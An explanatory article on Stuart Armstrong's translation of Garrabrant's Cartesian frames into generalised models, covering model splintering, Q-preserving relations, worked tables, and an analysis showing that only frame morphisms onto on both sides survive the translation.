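# Armstrong's "Cartesian Frames as Generalised Models" and model splintering

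## Generalised models and Cartesian frames

In February 2021 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published "Cartesian Frames as Generalised Models", a short post connecting two mathematical frameworks from AI safety research. Armstrong developed generalised models to study what happens to concepts and goals when one picture of the world replaces another. Each model lists ways the world might be and gives each a weight. Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, which are tables of what an agent can choose and what follows from each choice. The post rewrites these tables as generalised models whose features are the agent's options, the circumstances and the outcomes.

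Armstrong only sets out to see how the two frameworks relate. The comparison matters because a generalised model includes probabilities but doesn't mark which facts are up to an agent, while a Cartesian frame represents an agent's choices without probabilities. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong described a gain in capability as a change, presumably an improvement, in a system's model of the world. He expected goals that keep their original naive definition through such a change to go "hideously wrong". Such a change affects both what a system believes and what it can do, so anyone studying it would want both kinds of description. Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021) lists his talk on the connection in the programme of a summit on applying category theory, the branch of mathematics both frameworks use, to problems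 such as AI safety.

### Model splintering

Armstrong borrows an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a robot sorts objects into two bins, one for bleggs and one for rubes. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that don't glow and contain palladium. Because these features always occur together, the robot can sort the objects perfectly by colour alone or by texture alone. In *“Generalised” models*, the slides for his May 2021 talk, Armstrong puts a question mark next to a red, furred egg that doesn't glow and contains vanadium. Even careful measurement of this object won't tell the robot which bin to use. "Rube" had a clear meaning when redness and smoothness always occurred together, but now it has several possible meanings that classify this object differently.

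Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where a new model replaces an old one and concepts or goals from the old one no longer have a clear meaning. New detail does not always cause splintering. For example, if the robot learns that some rubes are really reddish purple, but all of them are still smooth cubes, then all the sensible ways of extending "rube" agree and the model has not splintered.

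Model splintering happens to people too. Armstrong's slides mention a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist of the 1980s, whose loyalties were compatible only while Yugoslavia held together. "Honour" once combined reputation, chastity, keeping one's word and a readiness for revenge in what felt like a single concept, and a machine built then to increase honour would be hard to instruct today. The slides also describe out-of-distribution behaviour, meaning what a machine-learning system does with inputs unlike its training data, as the current version of the problem. The two match less closely than they seem to, because a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs can misclassify its first white cat without any change to its model.

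One response would be to write down the perfect model in advance and ask how well the robot's model approximates it. Much theoretical work does this, the best-known example being AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its observations. Armstrong argued for studying the step from one imperfect model to the next instead. Some of his reasons are practical. Nobody has a complete system of morality to approximate, but people do manage to extend rough moral rules to new cases. And if somebody upstream removes most of the odd objects, the robot can do without a full theory of what makes something a rube, as long as it has a way to handle the few that get through.

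His more interesting reason is that the ideal can hide the event he wants to detect. When AIXI moves from classical physics to quantum mechanics, it shifts weight from some hypotheses to others, as it does after every observation, so nothing flags this shift as unusual. Anyone who says afterwards that a Bayesian with a rich enough set of hypotheses would have coped is assuming that the Bayesian already had the missing feature, which skips the hard part of working out what to do when a feature is missing.

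Armstrong wanted a formalism that could represent any model. His slides list Turing machines, neural nets and set theory among the things that can already do this. He also wanted the representation to be easy and the transitions between models to be understandable.

### Generalised models

A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them, called morphisms. An arrow from X to Y can be composed with an arrow from Y to Z to give an arrow from X to Z. The grouping of a longer chain makes no difference, and every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing. Sets with the functions between them are the standard example. A functor maps the objects and morphisms of one category to those of another, so that composing two arrows and then mapping the result is the same as mapping both and then composing. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a category theorist's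 review from May 2022, identifies functors as the benefit of this approach, because they would open generalised models to tools from other areas of mathematics. In *Generalised models as a category*, where Armstrong set out the definitions, he writes in a footnote that he is "not fully sold" on category theory but finds that fitting his structures into it makes him think carefully.

A generalised model is a triple (F, E, Q):

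- F is a set of features. Each feature has a name and a set of possible values, such as "temperature" with the positive numbers. Armstrong allows a feature to take no value (the temperature of a room that does not exist) or several at once.
- E is a set of states. A state assigns values to the features, and E contains the assignments that the model covers. Armstrong calls a state an "environment", which invites confusion, since that word has a different job in Cartesian frames.
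- Q is a weight on the states. It works like a probability distribution, except that the total need not be 1. Conditional probabilities are ratios of weights, so the total cancels out of them.

Armstrong's later post *Generalised models* describes a toy gas whose pressure P and volume V are whole numbers from 1 to 4, whose temperature T is a whole number from 1 to 16, and whose gas law is PV = T. If every triple of values counts as a state, there are 4 × 4 × 16 = 256 states. Q assigns probability 1/16 to each of the sixteen triples that obey the law and 0 to the rest. Q can then be used to predict any variable from any other. For example, three of the sixteen triples have T = 4 (with pressures of 1, 2 and 4), so given a temperature of 4, the probability that the pressure is 2 is one third. The equation appears in the model only as a pattern of zero and non-zero probabilities. The review *Examining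 Armstrong's category of generalized models* approves of this because two different sets of equations with the same predictions give the same generalised model, and nobody has to choose a language for writing theories down.

The morphisms are relations between states. Let r be a relation between the states of M0 and those of M1, that is, any list of pairs with one state from each. If X is a set of states in M0, write r(X) for all the states in M1 that r pairs with some member of X. Going the other way, r⁻¹(Y) collects the states in M0 that r pairs with some member of Y. The relation is a morphism if

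Q0(X) ≤ Q1(r(X)) for every set X of states in M0, and

Q1(Y) ≤ Q0(r⁻¹(Y)) for every set Y of states in M1.

Such a relation is called Q-preserving, a term from *Generalised models*. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the pairs. All the probability that leaves X must arrive in r(X), so r(X) must have at least as much probability as X. It may have more, since probability can also arrive from outside X.

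To check the condition on a small case, suppose a robot's model has three states for the next object: a blue egg with weight 0.5, a blue cube with 0.2 and a red cube with 0.3. A coarser model has only the colours, with weight 0.7 on blue and 0.3 on red. The relation r pairs each object with its colour.

| Set X | Q0(X) | r(X) | Q1(r(X)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue egg | 0.5 | blue | 0.7 |
| blue cube | 0.2 | blue | 0.7 |
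| red cube | 0.3 | red | 0.3 |
| blue egg, blue cube | 0.7 | blue | 0.7 |
| blue egg, red cube | 0.8 | blue, red | 1.0 |
| blue cube, red cube | 0.5 | blue, red | 1.0 |
| all three | 1.0 | blue, red | 1.0 |

In every row, the entry in the second column is no greater than the entry in the fourth. In the backward direction, the two values are equal, at 0.7 for blue, 0.3 for red and 1 for the pair. So r is Q-preserving.

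The definition permits lowering the weight on blue to 0.6 and leaving red unchanged, because weights need not add up to 1. Each single state still passes in both directions, since 0.5 and 0.2 are both below 0.6, and 0.6 is below 0.7. But the set of both blue objects fails, because its weight of 0.7 exceeds 0.6. *Generalised models* states the condition for single states only, which, read literally, would let a tenth of the weight vanish. The same post requires a merged state to carry the sum of the weights that went into it. Applying the condition to sets ensures this, so Armstrong must mean that version.

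Applied to X = M0 and Y = M1, the inequalities imply that the two models have the same total weight. They also imply that if following r forwards and then backwards from a set X returns exactly X, then X and r(X) have the same weight, since Q0(X) ≤ Q1(r(X)) ≤ Q0(X). The two blue objects form such a set, but the blue egg alone does not, because following r forwards and then backwards from it also returns the blue cube.

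The first consequence rules out some Bayesian updates, which one would expect to be allowed. Suppose the robot learns that the next object is blue and drops the red cube from its model. The new model then has no state corresponding to the red cube, which had weight 0.3, so the condition requires 0.3 ≤ 0, which is false. Armstrong's slides give Bayesian updates of this kind as a simple example right after stating the condition, but *Generalised models* says that they fail it, which is correct whenever the discarded states had any weight.

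For finite models, a relation passes the test exactly when one can assign weight to each related pair so that the amounts leaving each state add up to its weight in M0 and the amounts arriving add up to its weight in M1. This is the finite case of a theorem of Strassen's. *Couplings and Matchings* (2022) proves it purely combinatorially and shows that it is equivalent to Hall's marriage theorem, which gives the condition for matching every member of one group with a different acceptable partner from another. Armstrong interprets the weighted pairs as an underlying model of which M0 and M1 are two consistent views. There may be many such models. For example, if M0 and M1 each have two states of weight 0.5, and both states in M0 are related to both in M1, the states can be paired off in either of two ways, or each state's weight can be split between both.

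Q-preserving relations compose. If r goes from M0 to M1 and p from M1 to M2, then Q0(X) ≤ Q1(r(X)) ≤ Q2(p(r(X))), and the corresponding inequalities hold for the inverse relations. Generalised models therefore form a category with these relations as morphisms.

The features first come into use with feature-split models. A model is feature-split if its features fall into separate groups and its states are all the combinations of one assignment from each group. The toy gas is feature-split, with pressure, volume and temperature as three groups of one feature each. It qualifies even though Q ties temperature tightly to the other two, because the definition restricts only the states. A feature-split relation is a Q-preserving relation made of separate relations, one per group. It pairs two states when each group's relation pairs their corresponding parts. A relation that treated pressure differently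 depending on the temperature would not qualify.

### Cartesian frames

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant objects that traditional models of agency take as given an agent and an environment that exchange inputs and outputs in a simple, stable way, and that they commit to one way of dividing the world into variables. He wanted a framework that allows many such divisions and lets people compare them.

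A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, D, ⋆). A is the set of options open to the agent, D is the set of environments, and the rule ⋆ gives a possible world a ⋆ d for each option a and environment d. A finite frame is a table with options as rows, environments as columns and worlds as entries. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, illustrate it with a driver choosing a road, where the "worlds" are numbers for how much she likes the result:

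| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Whether she should take the seaside road depends on how likely rain is, but the frame doesn't include probabilities or preferences. Its numbers are only labels, though they look like utilities, and all that matters is which of them are the same. The frame therefore describes only what the agent could do, but one can add probabilities and utilities later.

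The basic question about such a table is what the agent can guarantee. A set S of worlds is ensurable if the agent has some option a with a ⋆ d in S for every environment d, which means that every entry in a's row is in S. The driver can ensure a 5 by taking the highway, but not a 7, which requires sunshine as well as the right road.

A frame morphism from (A0, D0, ⋆0) to (A1, D1, ⋆1), both over the same W, is a pair of maps going in opposite directions. The map g sends each option in A0 to an option in A1, and h sends each environment in D1 back to one in D0. They must satisfy

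g(a) ⋆1 d = a ⋆0 h(d) for every a in A0 and every d in D1.

Here a belongs to the first frame and d to the second, so neither frame's table has an entry for the pair until one of them is mapped to the other frame. We can map a forward and look up the result with d in the second table, or map d back and look up the result with a in the first. The condition requires both lookups to give the same world.

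Garrabrant and colleagues let the driver discover a country road that she rates 6 in any weather. There is a morphism from the old frame to the new one, with g sending each old road to itself and h leaving the weather unchanged. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the country road would need a counterpart in the old table that gives 6, and the old table has no 6. When there is a morphism from one frame to another, the second agent can ensure whatever the first can. If a guarantees S in the first frame, then g(a) guarantees S in the second, because g(a) ⋆1 d equals a ⋆0 h(d), which lies in S for every d. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list of the main definitions from Garrabrant's work, defines S as ensurable in a frame exactly when there is a morphism to that frame from the one-row table whose entries are the worlds in S.

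Morphisms compose, with the backward maps composed in reverse order, so the frames over a given W form a category. Mathematicians had already studied this category under the name Chu spaces.

### The eight-world frame

Armstrong illustrates his translation with a frame from Garrabrant. The agent chooses whether to think of green or red and, separately, whether to stay home or go for a walk. The environment either is safe or has bears.

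| | Safe | Bears |
|---|---|---|
| Green, home | w0 | w1 |
| Green, out | w2 | w3 |
| Red, home | w4 | w5 |
| Red, out | w6 | w7 |

Each of the eight worlds appears once, so the world determines both the option and the environment. The agent can ensure that it stays home, which is the set {w0, w1, w4, w5}. It can also ensure that it does not meet a bear on a walk, because staying home keeps it out of w3 and w7. It cannot ensure that there are no bears, since every row has an entry in the bears column. The agent can ensure a set exactly when the set contains both entries of some row. Of the 256 sets of worlds, 3⁴ = 81 contain no complete row, which leaves 175 that the agent can ensure.

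The worlds w0 and w4 differ only in which colour the agent is thinking about, as do w1 and w5, w2 and w6, and w3 and w7. Someone who doesn't care about colours can merge each pair and fill the same table with four coarser worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this kind of relabelling is a functor that changes the entries of every table but keeps the maps g and h of every morphism. Afterwards the "green, home" and "red, home" rows are identical, and so are the two "out" rows. The agent still has four options, but they give only two distinct sets of possible results.

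## How a Cartesian frame becomes a generalised model

A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are options, columns are environments and entries are worlds. In Armstrong's translation, each state of the generalised model is a triple (a, d, w) of an option, an environment and a world. The model contains all such triples, so E = A × D × W. The features fall into three groups, one for each part of the triple.

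For the eight-world frame this gives 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 states, most of which are impossible. One of them combines the option "green, home" and the safe environment with w7, the world in which the agent thinks of red and goes for a walk among bears. The model has to include such triples because it must be feature-split, and a feature-split model contains every combination of its groups. Only Q can exclude them.

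In the simplest version, each group has one feature, whose value is the name of the option, environment or world. Armstrong also gives a finer version, in which an option has one feature for colour and one for walking, and a world has one for colour and one for everything else. Colour then appears twice, as something the agent chooses and as a fact about the outcome. Any triple in which the two colours differ is impossible.

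The two frameworks use the words "environment" and "world" differently. The numbers in this table are for the eight-world frame with one feature per group.

| Word | In a Cartesian frame | In Armstrong's generalised models |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | a column of the table (2) | a whole state, including the option and the world (64) |
| World | an entry in the table (8) | any set of feature values (16,384) |

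The last number is large because Armstrong lets a feature take several values or none. The three features have 4 + 2 + 8 = 14 values in total, and these values have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets. In most of these subsets, the agent takes several options at once, or none. The 64 states are the subsets with exactly one value for each feature.

### From the table to the weights

In a frame, the option and the environment together fix the world. In terms of probability, the world a ⋆ d should have probability 1 given a and d, and every other world should have probability 0. The conditional probability Q(w | a, d) is the weight of (a, d, w) divided by the total weight of all the triples with that a and d. So the requirement on Q is

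Q(a, d, w) = 0 exactly when a ⋆ d ≠ w.

Each cell of the table therefore corresponds to one triple with positive weight. If the weight were zero, the conditional probability would be zero divided by zero. So the model has to give positive weight to every option in every environment, including options the agent would never take. Someone who is certain that there are no bears has to delete the bears column rather than give it zero weight.

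Armstrong gives each of the eight possible triples a weight of 1/8 and the other 56 a weight of 0. Any other eight positive numbers would fit the same table. To recover the table from the model, Armstrong looks up the one world for which Q is not zero for each option and environment. The frame records which triples are possible, and Q also gives their weights.

Garrabrant and colleagues leave it to later work to add probabilities for the environments, which would let their framework describe an agent that maximises expected utility. Q goes further, since it also puts weight on the options and can make them depend on the environment. This needs some care. Suppose the driver from the earlier example tends to take the seaside road when the sun is out, and Q reflects her habits:

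| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Highway | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Overall, rain has probability 0.4, cloud 0.2 and sun 0.4, so the seaside road is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.2 on average, less than the 5 she gets from the highway. But given that she takes the seaside road, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the average is 6. Her choice of road doesn't affect the weather, so the higher average is no reason to take the seaside road every day. A frame with probabilities only on its columns would give the 4.2 but not the 6.

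### What the agent can ensure

One can read off what the agent can ensure from Q, and here the exact weights don't matter. As long as there is at least one environment, an agent can ensure a set S of worlds exactly when it has an option a with Q(S | a) = 1. To see why, write Q(a, d) for the weight of the one possible triple with option a and environment d. Then

Q(S | a) = (sum of Q(a, d) over the environments d with a ⋆ d in S) ÷ (sum of Q(a, d) over all environments d).

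All these weights are positive, so the fraction equals 1 only if the sum in the numerator includes every environment. That happens exactly when every entry in a's row is in S, which is the definition of ensurable.

In the eight-world model, the option "green, home" gives probability 1 to staying home. The set of worlds without bears, {w0, w2, w4, w6}, has probability 1/2 whatever the agent does. If the chance of bears were one in a million, this probability would rise to 0.999999, but the agent still couldn't ensure that there were no bears. Q can represent how much better this position is, but the frame can't, because it is the same in both cases.

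Garrabrant calls a set S controllable if the agent has one option that ensures it and another that rules it out. In terms of Q, the agent can make the probability of S either 1 or 0. Staying home is controllable. In another of his examples, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, but there is also an environment in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born. In that environment, every option leads to the same world m. No option can bring the probability of S down to 0 if S contains m, or up to 1 if it doesn't. No set is therefore controllable, however small the weight on the meteor.

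### From frame morphisms to relations

A frame morphism (g, h) has one map going forward and one going backward, which a single function between states could not easily represent. A relation can, because it is just a list of pairs. Armstrong's relation r links (a0, d0, w) to (a1, d1, w) when

g(a0) = a1 and h(d1) = d0.

The relation is feature-split because it consists of g on the options, h in reverse on the environments, and the identity on the worlds.

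For example, suppose someone replaces the bears column with two columns, one for black bears and one for brown bears, and copies the old entries into both. Let g map each option to itself, and let h map both kinds of bear to "bears" and "safe" to itself. The relation r then links the old state "green, home, bears, w1" to two new states, one with black bears and one with brown bears. If the old state has weight 1/8, each new one has weight 1/16, and the other bear states split in the same way, r is Q-preserving.

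The condition on frame morphisms, g(a0) ⋆1 d1 = a0 ⋆0 h(d1), also has a simple meaning for r. Suppose r links (a0, d0, w) to (a1, d1, w). Then

a1 ⋆1 d1 = g(a0) ⋆1 d1 = a0 ⋆0 h(d1) = a0 ⋆0 d0,

so w is the right world for the first pair exactly when it is the right world for the second. In other words, r never links a possible triple to an impossible one. The converse holds as well. Take any a0 and d1, and let w be the world a0 ⋆0 h(d1). The triple (a0, h(d1), w) is possible, and r links it to (g(a0), d1, w). If that triple also has to be possible, then g(a0) ⋆1 d1 = w, which is the condition on frame morphisms. So being a frame morphism is a matter of which triples are possible, and being Q-preserving is a further requirement on how much weight they have.

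Composition carries over too. Let (g, h) lead from the first frame to the second and (g′, h′) from the second to the third. Following the two relations in turn links (a0, d0, w) to (a2, d2, w) when there is a middle state (a1, d1, w) such that

g(a0) = a1, h(d1) = d0, g′(a1) = a2 and h′(d2) = d1.

Substituting gives a2 = g′(g(a0)) and d0 = h(h′(d2)), which is the relation for the composite morphism. Conversely, if those two equations hold, setting a1 = g(a0) and d1 = h′(d2) gives the middle state. Translating the composite morphism therefore gives the same relation as composing the translated morphisms.

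### The category C(W) and the functor Φ

Armstrong collects these models into a category C(W), a subcategory of the category of all generalised models. Its objects are the feature-split models with states A × D × W whose weights satisfy the condition for some rule ⋆. Its morphisms are the relations that come from a frame morphism and are Q-preserving. Composition preserves both properties, and the identity relation has both.

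The functor Φ goes from C(W) to Chu(W), the category of Cartesian frames over W. It sends a model to its table and a relation to the pair (g, h), discarding the weights. Every finite frame is the image of some model under Φ, since one can give each cell of the frame's table the same positive weight. Armstrong argues that every frame morphism is also the image of some relation.

Φ is not an equivalence of categories, although Armstrong's post introduces it under the heading "The categorical equivalence". An equivalence has to match the morphisms between any two objects one to one with the morphisms between their images. Let M be the eight-world model with weights of 1/8. Let M′ have the same table, but with weight 3/16 on each of the four safe triples and 1/16 on each of the four with bears. Φ sends both models to the same frame.

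That frame has exactly one morphism to itself, because each world appears in only one cell, so g(a) ⋆ d = a ⋆ h(d) implies g(a) = a and h(d) = d. An equivalence would therefore need exactly one morphism from M to M′. The only candidate is the identity relation, but it would have to fit a weight of 1/8 into a state of weight 1/16. So C(W) has no morphism from M to M′, although the two models differ only in the probability of the bears. In his slides from May 2021, Armstrong calls Φ a surjective functor, which is a weaker claim than equivalence.

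### Dropping the colour of the thought

To merge the worlds that differ only in the colour of the agent's thought, let p send w4 to w0, w5 to w1, w6 to w2 and w7 to w3, and leave the other four worlds as they are. The table becomes:

| | Safe | Bears |
|---|---|---|
| Green, home | w0 | w1 |
| Green, out | w2 | w3 |
| Red, home | w0 | w1 |
| Red, out | w2 | w3 |

Frame morphisms only connect frames over the same set of worlds, so none connects the old table to this one. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, Garrabrant therefore uses a functor from the category of frames over W to the category of frames over the smaller set V = {w0, w1, w2, w3}.

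Both tables translate into objects of the category of generalised models, so a morphism can connect them. It links each state (a, d, w) to (a, d, p(w)), and each new state gets the total weight of the old states linked to it. This relation is Q-preserving because a set Y of new states has the same weight as the old states that lead to it, and a set X of old states has at most the weight of its image, since every state in X contributes its weight there. The relation changes the worlds, so it is not a morphism in C(W) or C(V), but it is one in the larger category. Armstrong lists this kind of coarse-graining among his simplest examples.

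The new model has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 states, and eight of them still have a weight of 1/8, because the colour remains part of the option. But one can now infer less from the world. In the old model, w0 implied that the agent was thinking of green. In the new one, "green, home" and "red, home" both lead to w0 when it is safe, so given w0 each colour has probability 1/2.

Coarsening the worlds doesn't change whether the agent can ensure a set of worlds, as long as the set can still be described using the coarse worlds. Given any option, a set S of coarse worlds has the same probability as the set of detailed worlds that p sends into S. The agent can ensure 7 of the 16 sets of coarse worlds, those that contain both w0 and w1 or both w2 and w3. Each corresponds to one of the 175 sets of detailed worlds it could ensure before.

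However, leaving details out of the worlds can change what the agent can observe. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* describes an AI that is given a number and has to say whether it is prime. The AI can give either answer without thinking and stay cool, or compute the right answer and heat up. It can also compute the answer and give the wrong one, or heat up for no reason and give a fixed answer. Garrabrant counts a fact as observable if, for any two options, the agent has an option that leads to the same worlds as the first when the fact holds and the same worlds as the second when it doesn't. If the worlds record heat, the AI can't observe whether the number is prime, because it has no option that always gives the correct answer and keeps it cool. If the worlds leave out heat, it can observe this by computing the answer. For any choice of weights, the coarse-graining relation between the two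 models is Q-preserving, and the number is equally likely to be prime in both. A morphism of generalised models can therefore preserve every probability in the coarser model and still change what the agent can observe.

Converting a frame from coarse worlds back to detailed ones is harder, because a coarse world may correspond to several detailed ones. Garrabrant and colleagues let the environment choose between them. In the four-world frame there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign a colour to every world, so each of the table's two columns becomes 16, making 32 in total. The environment now determines the colour in the resulting world, even if the agent's option is "green, home".

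A relation between generalised models can be reversed, since the definition of Q-preserving treats both models alike. The reversed relation leads back to the original eight-world model but doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct it. It links the coarse state "green, home, safe, w0" to two detailed states, one with w0 and one with w4. The original model assigns the whole 1/8 to the state with w0, but the relation would still be Q-preserving if each state had 1/16. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* attributes this kind of ambiguity to a mismatch in the definitions between relations, which only record whether states are compatible, and probabilities, which come in degrees.

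### Swapping agent and environment

Frames have a symmetry between agent and environment. Swapping the rows and columns of a frame's table gives its dual, in which the old environments become the options. Garrabrant shows that this turns every morphism (g, h) into a morphism (h, g) between the dual frames in the opposite direction.

We can do the same with a generalised model by swapping the feature group for options with the one for environments and keeping each state's weight. The relation r links (a0, d0, w) to (a1, d1, w) when g(a0) = a1 and h(d1) = d0. The relation for (h, g) links (d1, a1, w) to (d0, a0, w) under the same two equations, so it contains the same pairs as r, with each pair reversed and the two groups swapped. If r is Q-preserving, so is the new relation.

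Both steps are necessary for frames, since the driver's country road gave a morphism in one direction only. In the category of all generalised models, one can reverse any morphism without swapping anything, so the existence of a morphism can't show that one agent is more capable than another.

Q also treats options and environments the same way. The bears environment gives probability 1 to {w1, w3, w5, w7}, just as "green, home" gives probability 1 to staying home. In C(W), the agent differs from the environment only in the label on its group of features and in the rule that the map between options goes forward while the map between environments goes backward.

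## Which maps between frames survive the translation

Armstrong's main theorem is that every frame morphism comes from a morphism of generalised models. If (g, h) is a frame morphism from one table to another, there are weights for both tables that make the corresponding relation r Q-preserving. He proves the slightly stronger result that, for any weights Q0 that fit the first table, there are weights Q1 for the second that make r Q-preserving.

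The theorem holds when g and h are both onto, meaning that g reaches every option in the second frame and h reaches every environment in the first. It fails for all other maps between frames that have at least one option and one environment, including the maps that connect an agent to one with more options.

### The proof for onto maps

Write g⁻¹(a1) for the set of options that g sends to a1, and h⁻¹(d0) for the set of environments that h sends to d0. Pick an option a1 from the second frame, an environment d0 from the first, and a world w. The relation r links every state (a0, d0, w) with a0 in g⁻¹(a1) to every state (a1, d1, w) with d1 in h⁻¹(d0). All of r's pairs arise in this way, so they fall into separate blocks, one for each choice of a1, d0 and w. Weight can flow freely within a block but never from one block to another. So r is Q-preserving exactly when the two sides of every block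 have the same total weight:

Q0(g⁻¹(a1), d0, w) = Q1(a1, h⁻¹(d0), w).

Armstrong achieves this by sharing the weight on the left equally among the states on the right:

Q1(a1, d1, w) = Q0(g⁻¹(a1), h(d1), w) / #d1.

Here #d1 is the number of environments, including d1, that h maps to h(d1). In the earlier example with black and brown bears, #d1 is 2 for each kind of bear.

If h is onto, every d0 has at least one d1 to receive its weight, and the equal shares add up to the total on the left. Q1 must also fit the second table, with positive weight on (a1, d1, w) exactly when w = a1 ⋆1 d1. For any option a0 with g(a0) = a1, the condition on frame morphisms gives a0 ⋆0 h(d1) = a1 ⋆1 d1, so a0 contributes weight only to that world. If g is onto, at least one such a0 exists, so that world gets positive weight.

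For example, merging the duplicate rows of the four-world frame gives a two-row frame:

| | Safe | Bears |
|---|---|---|
| Home | w0 | w1 |
| Out | w2 | w3 |

The map g sends "green, home" and "red, home" to "home" and the other two options to "out", while h leaves the environment unchanged. The weight of each possible triple in the new model is the sum of the weights of two old ones, 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

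### Where the proof breaks

Suppose the agent in the two-row frame promises to stay home. Its new frame has only the "home" row, and there is a frame morphism from this one-row frame to the two-row frame, with g sending "home" to "home" and h leaving the environment unchanged. Because g sends nothing to "out", r links nothing to the triples (out, safe, w2) and (out, bears, w3). These triples are cells of the two-row table, so their weight must be positive. But r is Q-preserving only if their weight is at most that of the empty set, which is 0. No choice of weights meets both requirements. Armstrong's formula gives the two triples a weight of 0, which makes r Q-preserving, but the resulting model no longer fits the two-row table.

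The other map can fail too. Suppose someone deletes the bears column from the two-row frame. There is a morphism from the old frame to the new one in which g leaves the options unchanged and h sends "safe" to "safe". But h misses "bears", so r links the old bears triples to nothing, even though they have positive weight. Armstrong points out that #d1 is always at least 1, since d1 counts itself. This rules out division by zero, but it applies only to environments in the second frame. If h misses an environment in the first frame, no d1 receives its weight.

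The original definition in *Generalised models as a category* makes an exception for cases where both measures are undefined. That exception doesn't make the theorem true, because the empty set has a well-defined weight of 0. Armstrong relied on this in June 2021, when he proved that every Q-preserving relation has an underlying model. In that proof, he argued that a state with non-zero weight must have a partner, since its weight would otherwise have to be at most that of the empty set. The same argument rules out every frame morphism that isn't onto on both sides.

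Nobody seems to have published this point. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* criticises the choice of morphisms but doesn't discuss the theorem about frames.

### What the surviving maps can do

The maps that survive turn out to do very little. Suppose g and h are both onto, and compare the rows of g(a) and g(b) in the second table. Their entries in column d1 are

g(a) ⋆1 d1 = a ⋆0 h(d1) and g(b) ⋆1 d1 = b ⋆0 h(d1).

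Since h reaches every environment of the first frame, g(a) and g(b) have identical rows exactly when a and b do, so g can merge two options only if they are duplicates. The same argument with rows and columns swapped shows that h can merge two environments only if their columns are duplicates.

Garrabrant and colleagues call two frames biextensionally equivalent if deleting the duplicate rows and columns from both leaves the same table, apart from the names of the options and environments. They mostly treat such frames as interchangeable, reasoning that two acts with exactly the same outcomes are the same act for the agent. If g and h are both onto, the two frames are biextensionally equivalent, by the argument above. Deleting duplicates doesn't change what an agent can ensure, so C(W) has no morphism between two agents who can ensure different things.

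This excludes what Garrabrant and colleagues call committing, in which an agent gives up some of its options, and assuming, in which one rules out some environments. The exception is when the deleted rows or columns were duplicates, and even then the map itself does not survive. The driver who discovers a country road has undone a commitment not to take it, so the morphism from her old frame to her new one is also lost.

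Assuming is important in Garrabrant's framework because it can restore an agent's control. In his umbrella example, deleting the meteor's column lets the agent ensure either that it carries an umbrella or that it doesn't. C(W) can express the models before and after this change, but no morphism connects them.

Ensurability also no longer corresponds to the existence of a morphism from a one-row table. For the set {w0, w1}, that morphism goes from the "home" row to the two-row frame, and the translation doesn't preserve it. The weights still show that the set is ensurable, since "home" gives it probability 1.

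Garrabrant and colleagues also use morphisms to relate a team to its members. Suppose one person chooses the colour in the eight-world frame and another decides whether to go out. Seen by the first person, the second is part of the environment:

| | Home, safe | Home, bears | Out, safe | Out, bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | w0 | w1 | w2 | w3 |
| Red | w4 | w5 | w6 | w7 |

The member's frame has exactly two morphisms to the team's frame, one for each of the second person's choices. The morphism for staying home sends "green" to "green, home" and "red" to "red, home". In the other direction, it sends "safe" to "home, safe" and "bears" to "home, bears". It reaches only half of the team's options and half of the member's environments. The morphism for going out reaches only the other halves, so neither morphism survives the translation.

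Some maps are lost even between biextensionally equivalent frames. The four-world frame and the two-row frame are equivalent and have frame morphisms in both directions. From the two-row frame to the four-world frame, g can send "home" to either of the two "home" rows and "out" to either of the two "out" rows, which gives four morphisms. None of them is onto, because two options can't cover all four. If two finite frames have onto maps in both directions, they must have equally many options and equally many environments, so the maps only rename them. Finite frames therefore have morphisms in both directions in C(W) only when their names are the sole difference, and equivalence in Garrabrant's sense is usually lost.

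The reverse of the merging relation is a morphism in the larger category of generalised models. It links "home" to both "green, home" and "red, home", and splits the weight of 1/4 into two weights of 1/8. But it doesn't come from a frame morphism, since a map g can't send one option to two.

### Weaker conditions on the weights

In July 2021, Armstrong published a list of conditions that a relation might satisfy instead of, or as well as, being Q-preserving, to allow for cases where one of the two models is wrong. The last column of this table follows because r never links a possible triple to an impossible one. The partners of a possible triple (a0, d0, w) are therefore the triples (g(a0), d1, w) with d1 in h⁻¹(d0), and all of them have positive weight.

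| Condition on r | What it requires | Frame morphisms that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| General relation | nothing | all |
| Q-relational | every state of positive weight in M0 has a partner of positive weight in M1 | h onto |
| Q-functional | every such state has exactly one such partner | h onto and one-to-one |
| Q-birelational | r and its reverse are both Q-relational | g and h onto |
| Q-preserving | no set of states outweighs its partners, in either direction | g and h onto, with suitable weights |
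| Q-isomorphic | r is Q-preserving, and r and its reverse are both Q-functional | g and h onto and one-to-one, with suitable weights |

Each condition implies the ones above it, except that Q-birelational and Q-preserving relations need not be Q-functional. Armstrong proved that every Q-preserving relation is Q-birelational. A converse holds for frame morphisms. If r is Q-birelational, then g and h are onto, and his formula gives weights that make r Q-preserving.

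Armstrong calls the morphism for committing an inclusion because it goes from a model with fewer states to one with more. It is Q-relational and Q-functional, but not Q-birelational, because the options given up have no counterparts in the smaller model. The morphism for assuming is a restriction, which removes states. It satisfies none of the conditions on Q, like the Bayesian update in which the robot learns that the next object is blue. For Bayesian updates, Armstrong suggested applying the condition to the reversed relation, which is Q-functional, and this also works for assuming.

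Committing does better on the list only because its frame morphism goes from the agent with fewer options to the agent with more. Someone who makes a promise goes from more options to fewer, and in that direction committing is a restriction too.

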